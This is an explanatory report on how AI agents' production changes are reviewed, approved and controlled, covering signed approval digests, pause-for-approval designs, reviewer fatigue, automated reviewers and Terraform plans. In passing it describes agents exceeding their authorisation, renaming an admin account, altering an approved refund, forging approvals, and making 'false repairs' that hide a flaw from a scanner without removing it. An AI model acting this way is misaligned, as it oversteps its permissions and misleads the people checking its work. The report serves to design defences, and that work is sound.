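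A language model removes the need to write comparison rules for each tool, but its comparison can be wrong. If a customer bought two £40 lamps and both arrived broken, the model could mistake the second refund for a repeat of the first. The agent would then receive the old confirmation and report success, leaving the customer £40 short. Checking the approved proposal's number would distinguish the two refunds.

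### How often restoring the agent is enough

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly built to answer research questions. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

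Repeating the fault is particularly harmful when the plan includes outside effects. If the shop's agent has misread a policy as granting a £40 refund for every late parcel, restoring it to the start of the day makes it send the same refunds again. Somebody has to correct the plan before the agent continues.

Someone also has to notice the error before anything can be restored. In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents saw evidence against their mistaken belief before the run failed, but they acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error.

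These figures are rough because a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how closely people would agree with it. For 88 runs, they compared the step where Claude located the error with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of those runs, though the annotators were answering a slightly different question. The figure of 35 is also a judgement about what would have happened, since nobody restored the agents and ran them again.

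The runs also provide little evidence about outside effects, because the tasks were set in sandboxes and hardly ever involved shared or outside systems. Wang and colleagues take an example from a different collection, in which an agent worked in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended, 81 turns later. Restoring the agent would have let it try again, but its account would still have had the wrong name, and the person who received the question would still have had a message meant for Alex.

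## Human review and promotion to production

Nobody can unsend a message or reliably recall a payment, so the review before promotion is the last chance to stop a mistaken one. It protects users only if the reviewer knows what the change will do and the program applies exactly what the reviewer approved.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Approval prompts often show a command and leave the reviewer to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (some reports are in both groups). A prompt for "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

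Database commands can be just as opaque, because the same line may change one row or 901. The shop should run the change on a copy first and have a program, rather than the agent, list the rows that changed. For the agent that corrected one address and tidied 900 postcodes, the clerk's screen could show:

- Request: the customer's email, which asks for a new street on record 4412
- Effect: 901 customer records change, and the request mentions one of them
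- Tests: the delivery system accepted all 901 addresses
- Not tested: label printing, because the copy has no connection to the printer
- Way back: a program restored the old values on the copy, and they matched the original

The stray edits passed every test, but the clerk can see them by comparing the effect with the request. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

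A program should also compare the checks the team requires with the ones that ran and list what was left untested, because an agent may not detect its own omissions.

Human reviewers should read the agent's own summary of a change last. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews agents' actions without seeing their explanations, because an agent could talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tools' results, the reviewer did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond users' instructions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a similar result from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who restored a model's ability to find faults in code by removing misleading descriptions rather than warning it about them. Both results concern models, but a clerk who first reads "corrected the customer's address" may also check only the address.

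### Tying approval to exact content

Suppose a clerk approves proposal 318, a £40 refund for a broken lamp. Before the payment goes out, the agent rereads the order, decides that ten lamps were broken and changes the amount to £400. If the shop recorded only that somebody approved proposal 318, the payment program will send £400 on the clerk's authority.

The approval should therefore refer to the proposal's content as well as its number. A program can do this with a digest, a short string that it calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters. Changing anything in the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The process then runs as follows:

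1. Freeze the proposal. The system saves every field of it in a fixed format, along with any scripts it will run.
2. Compute the digest of the frozen proposal.
3. Review. The clerk's screen loads the frozen proposal, so the clerk sees the content that the digest covers.
4. Sign. When the clerk approves, an approval service records the digest, the clerk's name, the time and an expiry time. It signs the record with a secret key, and other programs can use a matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered it.
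5. Check. A promotion program with its own identity recalculates the digest from the proposal it is about to apply. It refuses if the digests differ, the signature is invalid, the approval has expired or the base-version check fails.
6. Apply once. The program applies the change and marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it again.

If the agent now changes £40 to £400, the digests no longer match and the payment program rejects the payment. The agent has to submit a new proposal.

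Many of these controls appear as separate recommendations in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to sign authorised commands, check the integrity of task definitions and verify authorisation at every request. If a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can later exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

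A digest protects only what the frozen proposal includes. If it covers the command "python3 setup.py" but not the script, the agent can rewrite the script after approval and the digest will still match. A proposal to install "the latest version" of a package has the same weakness, because the latest version may change after approval. The proposal should contain the script itself and the exact version number.

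Human review doesn't help if the agent can approve its own changes. An agent that can read the key used to sign approvals, or control a browser in which the reviewer is logged in, can produce a valid approval. The key needs the same protection as a production password, and approval should include a step that the agent can't complete. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules that determine which changes need approval.

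An approval can reasonably expire sooner than the proposal. The shop might let a refund wait seven days for a clerk to review it but require the program to pay it within an hour of approval, because the clerk judged the order as it stood at the time of approval.

### Two designs that pause the agent

Wazuh, which makes security monitoring software, describes in *Changes and approvals* how its Vesper service controls an agent that inspects and changes Wazuh servers. In Manual mode, Vesper records each proposed change as pending and suspends the agent's run. An administrator sees which machine the command would run on, then approves or dismisses the change. If the administrator approves it, Vesper sends exactly that command to that machine, then resumes the run and gives the agent the result. If the administrator dismisses it, Vesper resumes the run and tells the agent about the refusal, so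 the agent can change its plan or explain what it would have needed.

Vesper's two other modes are Auto, which runs changes immediately and records them, and Read only, which blocks them. Vesper, not the agent, determines which commands count as reads. It rechecks the mode before every command, so an administrator can stop changes partway through a run. In every mode, Vesper blocks a few operations that would destroy a whole system, such as reformatting a file system.

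The administrator approves a shell command that runs with full control of the machine. If the command calls a script, the administrator may not be able to tell from the command what it will do. Only administrators can start a conversation in which the agent may request changes, and only administrators can approve those changes, but the same administrator can do both. Requiring a second person to approve risky changes would be safer.

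Vesper offers no undo for a change that failed or timed out, because part of it may have taken effect and an undo written for the complete change could make things worse. The agent's planned undo stays visible, but Wazuh tells administrators to check the machine before reversing anything.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, pauses the agent inside a program that the model has written. In the example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a user asks an agent to find an onboarding guide, or write one if none exists:

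1. The model's program searches the knowledge base. Searching changes nothing, so Cloudflare's runtime, the software that executes the program, allows it at once and records the result.
2. The search finds nothing, so the program calls a save function that the developer has marked as needing approval. The runtime pauses before the call and makes the function's name and the proposed document available for review.
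3. When the user approves, the runtime replays the program. It supplies the recorded search result instead of searching again, and then saves the document.
4. If the user later changes their mind, the runtime calls a revert function that deletes the document.

Replaying the recorded result avoids repeating finished work and keeps the program on the path it took before the pause. But if a colleague saves an onboarding guide while the approval is pending, the replayed search still finds nothing, and the program saves a second guide. To catch this, the runtime would have to repeat the search before saving. Reverting the save may also come too late, because the document becomes searchable within seconds and a new employee may follow its instructions before anyone deletes it.

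The model in Cloudflare's example can search and save but has no tool for approving saves. The sample code does not check who calls the approval function, though, and the test script approves the first pending save automatically. That is fine for a demonstration, but a real system needs to put approval behind a login that the agent can't use.

### How well people review

Both designs depend on somebody reading the proposal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier account. These approval rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

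Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

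The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so developers guarding their own database might do better. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own automated reviewer, which it wanted to make the default. The stakes were just as low at the start of the session, so low stakes don't explain the decline. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

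One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent can edit files in its project folder and contact approved servers without asking. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside those limits, where a mistake can do more damage.

Reviewers who get fewer prompts are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A review screen should therefore make rejecting or amending a proposal as easy as approving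 it.

A good reputation can also make reviewers less careful. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers checked briefs from a drafter with a 30% error rate. When told the true rate, they looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. Throughout the experiment, reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the percentages may not apply to people. Still, telling clerks that an agent is nearly always right gives them a reason to stop checking.

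### Approving actions, tasks or classes of change

The shop can choose how much each approval covers:

| Unit of approval | The reviewer's question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | May the agent run this command? | Many prompts, and no view of what the commands do together |
| Each task | Should this finished set of changes go live? | A small error can hide in a large proposal |
| Each class of change | Which changes may a program approve by itself? | One bad rule approves every change that matches it |

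People seem to pay more attention to whole tasks than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach, but the rejection suggests that the user read it. Reviewing a whole task also exposes harm spread over several steps, as in the chat message that leaked a key from a log.

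Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends reviewing both the plan and the result. The agent first writes down which files it will change, in what order, and which tests will prove that the change works. The engineer asks which step is riskiest and which alternatives the agent rejected, and the agent can't edit anything until the engineer accepts the plan. A later review compares the finished edits with the plan. Reviewing the plan takes extra time, but correcting a plan wastes less effort than discarding finished work.

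Approving classes of change saves the most time, but people write the rules poorly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote their own policies with participants who reviewed each action. In the first sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task allowed, than individual review did. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the difference could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points. Individual review also worked poorly, with participants approving 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts.

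Rules that users write to avoid interruptions tend to be too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of the rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or call outside services.

### Review capacity

Agents can produce proposals faster than people can review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

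| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

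Quality at the company did not obviously drop. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using the tools. It shows how review changed under a heavier load, but not whether the lost reviews would have caught anything important.

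The shop could run into the same problem with far fewer changes. If its agents submit 120 proposals a day and a clerk needs six minutes to review each, the reviews take 12 hours. A single clerk working eight hours gets through 80, so the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 200 after five days, with many of the proposals prepared from outdated records. To keep up, the clerk would have to spend only four minutes on each.

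If pre-approved rules handle 80% of the proposals, the clerk reviews the remaining 24 in 2.4 hours. Nobody reads the other 96, so their safety depends on the rules. Suppose one rule approves any address change that the delivery system accepts and that cites an email from the customer. It would also approve a valid address entered on the wrong customer's record, or a request from a fraudster who forged the sender's address. A clerk might miss one such case, but the rule would approve every one that met its conditions.

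Each rule for automatic approval needs limits that a program can check. A rule for address changes, for example, could allow only one customer per proposal, allow edits only to the street and postcode fields, and exclude customers with a parcel already on its way. A daily maximum on automatic approvals would stop a faulty agent from changing thousands of records under a valid rule. Each rule should go through review like any other change, and each automatic approval should record which version of the rule allowed it.

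*Counting the Bandages* recommends auditing about 3/q changes at random and finding no errors before claiming that a kind of task needs no review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. For a 1% limit, that means about 300 audits. If 1% of changes were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random audits would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean audits are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%.

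At six minutes each, those audits take 30 hours. A clerk who does five a day needs 60 working days to finish them, and the count has to start again if the shop changes the rule or the agent's model. Even then, an error rate just under 1% would let through almost one bad change among the 96 each day. That may be tolerable for product descriptions but not for refunds.

### Automated reviewers

Another model can review the proposals that a fixed rule can't judge. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It lets the agent read files and edit the project's files without a check, and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to a reviewing model. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, it reasons through the same information more carefully before deciding.

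In Anthropic's tests, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the careful check reduced this to 0.4%. But the complete process missed about nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

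Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, far more than the testers did. Having a person review the commands it allowed would have helped little. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They had refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so to some extent, people and the model missed the same commands.

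Two models may share even more, especially if they come from the same company or were trained on similar data. Suppose the shop's agent and its reviewer each make a mistake on 5% of proposals. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of proposals, or one in 400. If they always made the same mistakes, both would be wrong on 5%, and the reviewer would catch none of the agent's mistakes.

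Suppose two customers are called J. Smith and the agent updates the wrong one. A second model that reads the same email and search result may well choose the same customer. It would do better with evidence the agent didn't use, such as the email address on each customer's record. An ordinary program could also compare the addresses. The shop could use a model from another company, but it should measure how often both models fail on the same proposals before treating them as independent.

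The shop can measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes by planting known ones among real proposals. But *Counting the Bandages* cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that planted faults can make a reviewer look better than it is, so the shop should also test its reviewers on mistakes its agents have really made.

Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than the way people typically click through prompts, but not that it should replace careful review. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. So the shop could use an automated reviewer for most proposals and have its clerks review the few that could do serious harm.

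### Matching the approval to the risk

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to base approval on risk, classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, decide when human approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly judged a deletion harmless could also decide that nobody needed to check it.

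For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. For high stakes, they recommend agreement among agents and approval by a person. They want a person to approve high-impact actions before they run, and name system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of costly mistakes. The thresholds are left to each organisation, so the shop might set them like this:

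| Proposed change | Impact | Can the shop reverse it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo in a product description | Low | Yes | Rule, with random audits |
| Correct a customer's address, with no parcel on its way | Moderate | Usually | Rule and automated reviewer |
| Refund £40 | Moderate | Not reliably | One clerk |
| Delete a table of customer records | High | Only from a backup | Two people, after a test restore |

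For changes that could stop the whole business, an IT department may also consult a change advisory board. Approval by several agents is the weakest of the agencies' recommendations, because agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. In the shop's scheme, this risk is a reason to combine the automated reviewer with a rule instead of adding more agents.

The agencies also recommend that a person be able to interrupt the agent while it works, and audit and reverse what it did afterwards. They advise that, until standards and testing methods mature, organisations put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop should not yet let an agent even propose deleting customer tables.

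The agencies advise holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved them. In one of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, because its permissions let it write anywhere on the file system. Splitting that request into two proposals would let the organization install the patch at once and keep the logs until an administrator had found out why someone wanted them deleted.

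## Baselines, change plans and drift in configuration management

Reviewing a changed firewall rule is harder than checking a corrected address against a customer's email, because the reviewer has to know how the firewall is supposed to be set and which programs rely on it. Configuration management is the practice of recording how systems should be set up, controlling changes to them and checking that they still match the records. IT departments worked this way long before AI agents existed, and an agent that changes servers or networks can work under the same rules.

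### What the records contain

| Term | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration item | A component that the organisation records and controls as a unit | The firewall, the customer database, each web server |
| Baseline | The configuration of an item that people have reviewed and agreed, and that may change only through change control | The firewall accepts connections on port 443 and no other port |
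| Configuration database | A record of the items and the links between them | The checkout program runs on three web servers and uses the customer database |
| Desired state | A description of how a system should be, which a tool can compare with the live system | A file that lists the servers, the database and the firewall rules |

A baseline, the configuration people approved, is easy to confuse with a proposal's base version, which is the state of production when the agent started work. The two match only if nobody has changed production without approval, so an agent that assumes the live firewall configuration is correct may build on somebody's mistake.

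The links between systems in a configuration database help a reviewer predict the effects of a change. If an agent proposes restarting a shop's customer database, the reviewer can see that the checkout program depends on it and schedule the restart for night. This only works if someone recorded the link.

Describing a desired state also makes retries safer. An agent that repeats the command "add a web server" may create two. If it instead writes "there are three web servers", a tool can apply that description twice and still end up with three, as long as it recorded the result of the first attempt.

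### What NIST's controls require

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems that many companies also use. Its control CM-3, Configuration Change Control, requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change need control, approve or reject each proposed change of those kinds, and record the decision. CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse a change's possible effects on security and privacy before making the change, as NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)* sets out. Open Security Architecture reproduces guidance that extends this analysis to effects on suppliers and to whether the change calls for additional safeguards.

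Under an extra requirement, described in myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, the organisation must analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one, and look for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility and intentional malice. An agent's changes may be malicious because an attacker can plant instructions in a document that the agent reads.

The separation can be physical or logical. Either way, it must prevent activity in the test environment from affecting the live system and keep live information from entering the test environment by accident. A sandbox that cannot reach production meets the first condition but fails the second if it contains customers' addresses that were copied there by accident.

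NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a failure could do. CM-4 applies at all three levels and CM-3 at moderate and high, but CM-4(1), which requires testing changes in a separate environment, applies only at high. An organisation that lets agents make changes has good reason to use a separate test environment at the lower levels too, since an agent can make many mistakes before anyone notices the first.

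*Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128; Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) gives federal organisations supporting guidance on configuration management controls. It treats security as part of ordinary configuration management. NIST is now adapting the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems, and its proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents.

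### From an edited file to an applied plan

Infrastructure as code keeps the desired state of servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool changes the live system to match. An agent can then propose a new server in a pull request, as it would a code edit. Terraform is the most widely used tool, with a 62% market share in 2025 according to a figure cited in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

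Terraform compares the files with two other things. One is its stored state, a record of the resources it manages and their settings when it last checked. The other is the live system, which it reads by asking the cloud provider about each resource. A change goes through these steps:

1. Edit. The agent changes a file on its own branch. It needs no production credential for this.
2. Compare. A separate program runs the command "terraform plan". Terraform updates its picture of each recorded resource from the live system and compares the result with the edited files.
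3. Plan. Terraform lists the actions that would make the live system match the files: create, update in place, delete or replace. The program saves this plan, and nothing in production has changed yet.
4. Review. A person reads the edit and the plan together.
5. Apply. The promotion program gives the saved plan to "terraform apply", which carries out the listed actions and updates the stored state.

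Saving the plan matters because "terraform apply" otherwise makes a new one, which may differ from the plan the reviewer read. Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the stored state has changed since the plan was made, much like a base-version check. This check misses settings an engineer changes in the cloud provider's web console, because those changes don't alter the stored state. The shop can make a second plan just before applying the first and stop if the two list different actions.

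Terraform can run programs named in the configuration files while it prepares a plan, so a harmful edit could take effect before anyone approves it. The shop should therefore plan in an isolated environment with a read-only credential. Stored state and saved plans can also contain plain-text passwords, so the agent should get a filtered copy of the plan instead of the file itself.

### A one-line edit that replaces a database

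Suppose a security scanner reports that the shop's customer database on Amazon's cloud does not encrypt its storage. The agent adds the line "storage_encrypted = true" to the database's entry in the file. In the pull request, this looks like an obvious improvement.

Amazon can't switch on encryption for an existing database of this kind. The only way for Terraform to match the file is to delete the database and create an encrypted one, and the plan says so (shortened here):

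```
# aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
      ~ address           = "customers.shop.example" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would have the right settings but no customer data, because Terraform manages the database server and not the rows inside. Amazon also deletes the automatic backups with the database by default, although a final snapshot survives if the file specifies one. To encrypt the data safely, the shop has to take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it, create a new database from the copy and move its programs over during some downtime, while nobody is placing orders. A reviewer who read only the edited line would have approved replacing the database with an empty one, when the agent meant to encrypt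 the existing data.

Renaming can have the same result. If the agent changes the database's label in the file from "customers" to "customer_db", the recorded database no longer has an entry in the file, and the new entry has no recorded database. Terraform therefore plans to delete the existing database and create a new one. Adding a "moved" block to the file shows that both labels refer to the same database, so Terraform deletes nothing. Yang and colleagues had to add such blocks when they scored agents' work, because Terraform would otherwise have reported a deletion and a creation when an agent had only chosen a different name.

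A program can catch both cases, because Terraform can also print the plan in a machine-readable format. The program should look for any deletion of stored data rather than for the word "replaced", which doesn't appear when a new label causes the deletion. Under the shop's approval rules, such a deletion would need two approvers and a test restore.

Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting rejects any plan to delete a resource, but it is in the same file as the rest of the resource's entry, so the agent can remove it in the same edit. Amazon's deletion protection is safer, as long as neither the agent nor the promotion program has permission to turn it off.

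### What a plan leaves out

A plan predicts which requests Terraform will send to the cloud provider, and reviewers can easily take it for a prediction of everything that will happen. It leaves out several things:

- Some values do not exist until Terraform applies the plan. The new database's address appears only as "known after apply", so a reviewer can't check whether the checkout program will connect to it.
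- The provider may refuse a request, for instance because the shop has reached its limit on servers or another customer has taken a name. Terraform doesn't undo the actions it has already completed, so production can end up between the old configuration and the new one.
- The provider may also fail without reporting an error. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026), in *RIVA*, describe how a cloud fault could create a server without its intended firewall rules while Terraform reports success.
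- A plan lists changes to settings and not their effects on running services. A larger database server appears as one changed value, even if the database has to restart and customers can't pay for several minutes.
- Resources that somebody created outside Terraform are missing from the plan altogether.

The shop can find some of these problems by first applying the files in a separate cloud account, in the spirit of CM-4(1), and running a test order there. That takes longer than cloning a database, and the shop has to rent a second set of servers while the test runs.

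### Whether agents' repairs remove the weakness

Fixing a scanner's findings seems well suited to an agent, since each finding names a rule and a place in a file. Chauhan (2026) tested this in *IaC-Guard-V* on 70 faulty configuration files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers. The files came from Checkov's test collection. Checkov is a scanner that checks configuration files against a list of security rules. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs. A repair counted as verified if Checkov could still read the file, no longer reported the original finding and reported no new kind of finding.

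These are the shares of verified repairs for the 50 Terraform files:

| Model | General request to fix the file | Request that names the rule | Named rule, with up to two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Before each retry, the model got Checkov's report on its failed attempt. Opus fixed 17 files on the first try, 28 on the second and one on the third. On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models succeeded every time, even without retries.

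The figures in the first column are low partly because the test's general request did not say which weakness to fix. But models given the rule did even worse. Chauhan suggests that they focused on one resource and missed others in the same file with the same fault, or made errors when putting the whole file into the required answer format.

In one failure, the rule required encrypted disks, but Sonnet turned off the server's public internet address instead. The edit looked like a security improvement, so a hurried reviewer might have accepted it. Checkov still reported the unencrypted disks, and Sonnet found the right fix on its second attempt.

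"Verified" has a narrow meaning here, because the checks rely on one scanner and Chauhan never ran "terraform plan". Missing encryption was the easiest fault to repair. After retries, 97% of these repairs were verified, and the usual fix was to add a single line. The edit that would delete the shop's customer database is this kind of repair, and it could have passed all three checks.

A cleared finding doesn't prove that the weakness is gone, either. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models on 96 files, giving each model one repair attempt per file, or 288 attempts in total. Of the files, 68 came from real projects and 28 were test files with one planted fault each. The targeted finding disappeared in 83.3% of repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 89.6% by GPT-4o and 87.5% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

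For repairs that produced a usable plan, Alsaid and colleagues compared the plans before and after, and human annotators judged whether the repair had removed the weakness. They counted a repair as false if it cleared the finding but left the weakness in place. The annotators found no false repairs in the test files with planted faults, but they found many in real files. Only 14 repairs of real files per model produced a usable plan, and ten of Gemini's, nine of GPT-4o's and eight of Claude's were false. One more repair per model did not clear the finding. In the typical case they describe, a policy let an account act on every resource the company had. The model rearranged the policy so that Checkov no longer detected the problem, but the account kept its access.

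These rates are much less certain than they look. For Gemini, Alsaid and colleagues also filled in missing parts of the test setup so that more of the real files would produce a plan. The annotators judged 31 repairs in that group and found none false, though three failed to clear the finding. The totals suggest that the 71% rate did not include these files. If so, 10 of Gemini's 45 repairs of real files were false, or 22%.

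Nine of Gemini's ten false repairs also concern a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a check on permissions, but Checkov uses that ID for a rule requiring networks to keep traffic logs. Until somebody resolves this mismatch, the study is better evidence that false repairs can happen than of how often they do.

Nine of Gemini's ten false repairs introduced a new Checkov finding, although Alsaid and colleagues say that false repairs passed every automated check. Comparing complete scans from before and after each repair, as Chauhan did, would have flagged those nine. It would also have flagged ten of Gemini's 23 sound repairs to the test files, so a new finding justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a repair is false.

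Retries may make false repairs more likely, because a model that keeps trying until the scan passes will accept any edit that passes. The agent should therefore be given the rule's purpose as well as its number, and a separate check should test for the weakness itself. For permissions, for example, a policy simulator can calculate what an account could do under the new policy.

### A port opened by hand

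Drift is a difference between a system's recorded configuration and its actual one. It often begins with a sensible decision made in a hurry:

1. On Saturday night, the shop's connection to its payment company fails. An engineer opens port 8443 on the firewall through the cloud provider's console, so that the payment company can use a backup route. Orders go through again.
2. The engineer doesn't edit the Terraform file, which still lists only port 443.
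3. On Tuesday, a colleague asks an agent to give one web server a bigger disk. The agent changes one number in the file.
4. Terraform finds an open port that the file doesn't mention. It plans two actions, enlarging the disk and closing port 8443.
5. The reviewer sees an unexplained open port about to close, thinks this is a good thing and approves the plan.
6. Terraform closes the port. If the payment company is still using the backup route, customers can no longer pay.

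The agent and Terraform both worked correctly, but the file no longer described what the shop needed. Closing a port can also be the right change. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of an operator who opens a port for remote login during an incident and forgets about it. The next routine application of the file would then remove a security hole. The plan looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out why somebody opened the port.

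Terraform may also miss the open port. If the file lists all the firewall's rules in one entry, Terraform detects an extra rule. But if each rule is a separate resource, a rule added by hand isn't in the stored state, so Terraform doesn't check for it and the port stays open without appearing in any plan.

Manual changes are common enough that forbidding them is unrealistic. In interviews at a large cloud provider, Yang and colleagues found that engineers bypass the files to fix incidents quickly, try out performance settings and turn on extra logging while looking for a fault. Drift can also cause an approved change to fail, because a sandbox built from the files lacks the manual changes.

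The promotion program can prevent the Tuesday failure by comparing the plan with the proposal's target field. The proposal covers one disk, so the program should refuse a plan that also changes the firewall. The shop can also run "terraform plan" every night on files that nobody has edited. Any action in that plan is either drift or an approved change that nobody has applied.

### Writing live changes back into the files

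If the shop decides to keep port 8443 open, somebody has to add it to the file. Yang and colleagues built an agent system, NSync, to do this. It relies on the fact that every change to a cloud system, whether it comes from Terraform, the web console or a script, ends up as a request to the cloud provider, and the provider logs those requests. NSync works as follows:

1. It removes requests that only read data, along with repeated attempts.
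2. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The request's name can be misleading. One that "authorizes" incoming traffic, for example, updates an existing firewall.
3. A program groups the requests by resource and keeps only changes that lasted. If an engineer detached a disk and attached it again, the two requests cancel out.
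4. An agent edits the Terraform files to include the lasting changes. It can't apply anything, but it can call a read-only tool that reports which resources still differ from the files.
5. The agent reviews its own edits for unnecessary changes and saves what it learned about the project for next time.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They compared it with an ordinary agent that had a command line and file-editing tools, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both. NSync produced a correct edit on a single attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for the ordinary agent. When each had three attempts, at least one was correct in 97% of cases for NSync and 71% for the ordinary agent. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a team that takes the first edit it gets, since benefiting from three attempts requires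 someone to work out which one is right.

Terraform treats the files as correct, so its plan for a drifted system would undo the live changes. This sometimes misled the ordinary agent into concluding that applying the plan was the solution. In the shop's case, that would close port 8443 when the task was to record it. NSync's reporting tool leaves out the proposed changes and lists only the differences. Without the tool, NSync's three-attempt success rate on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

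NSync treats all drift as intentional, and Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. If an engineer forgot to close a remote-login port, NSync would write the open port into the file and make a temporary hole part of the desired state. Its edits therefore need the same review as any other proposal. The reviewer can find out from the provider's log who opened the port and when, but has to ask the engineer why.

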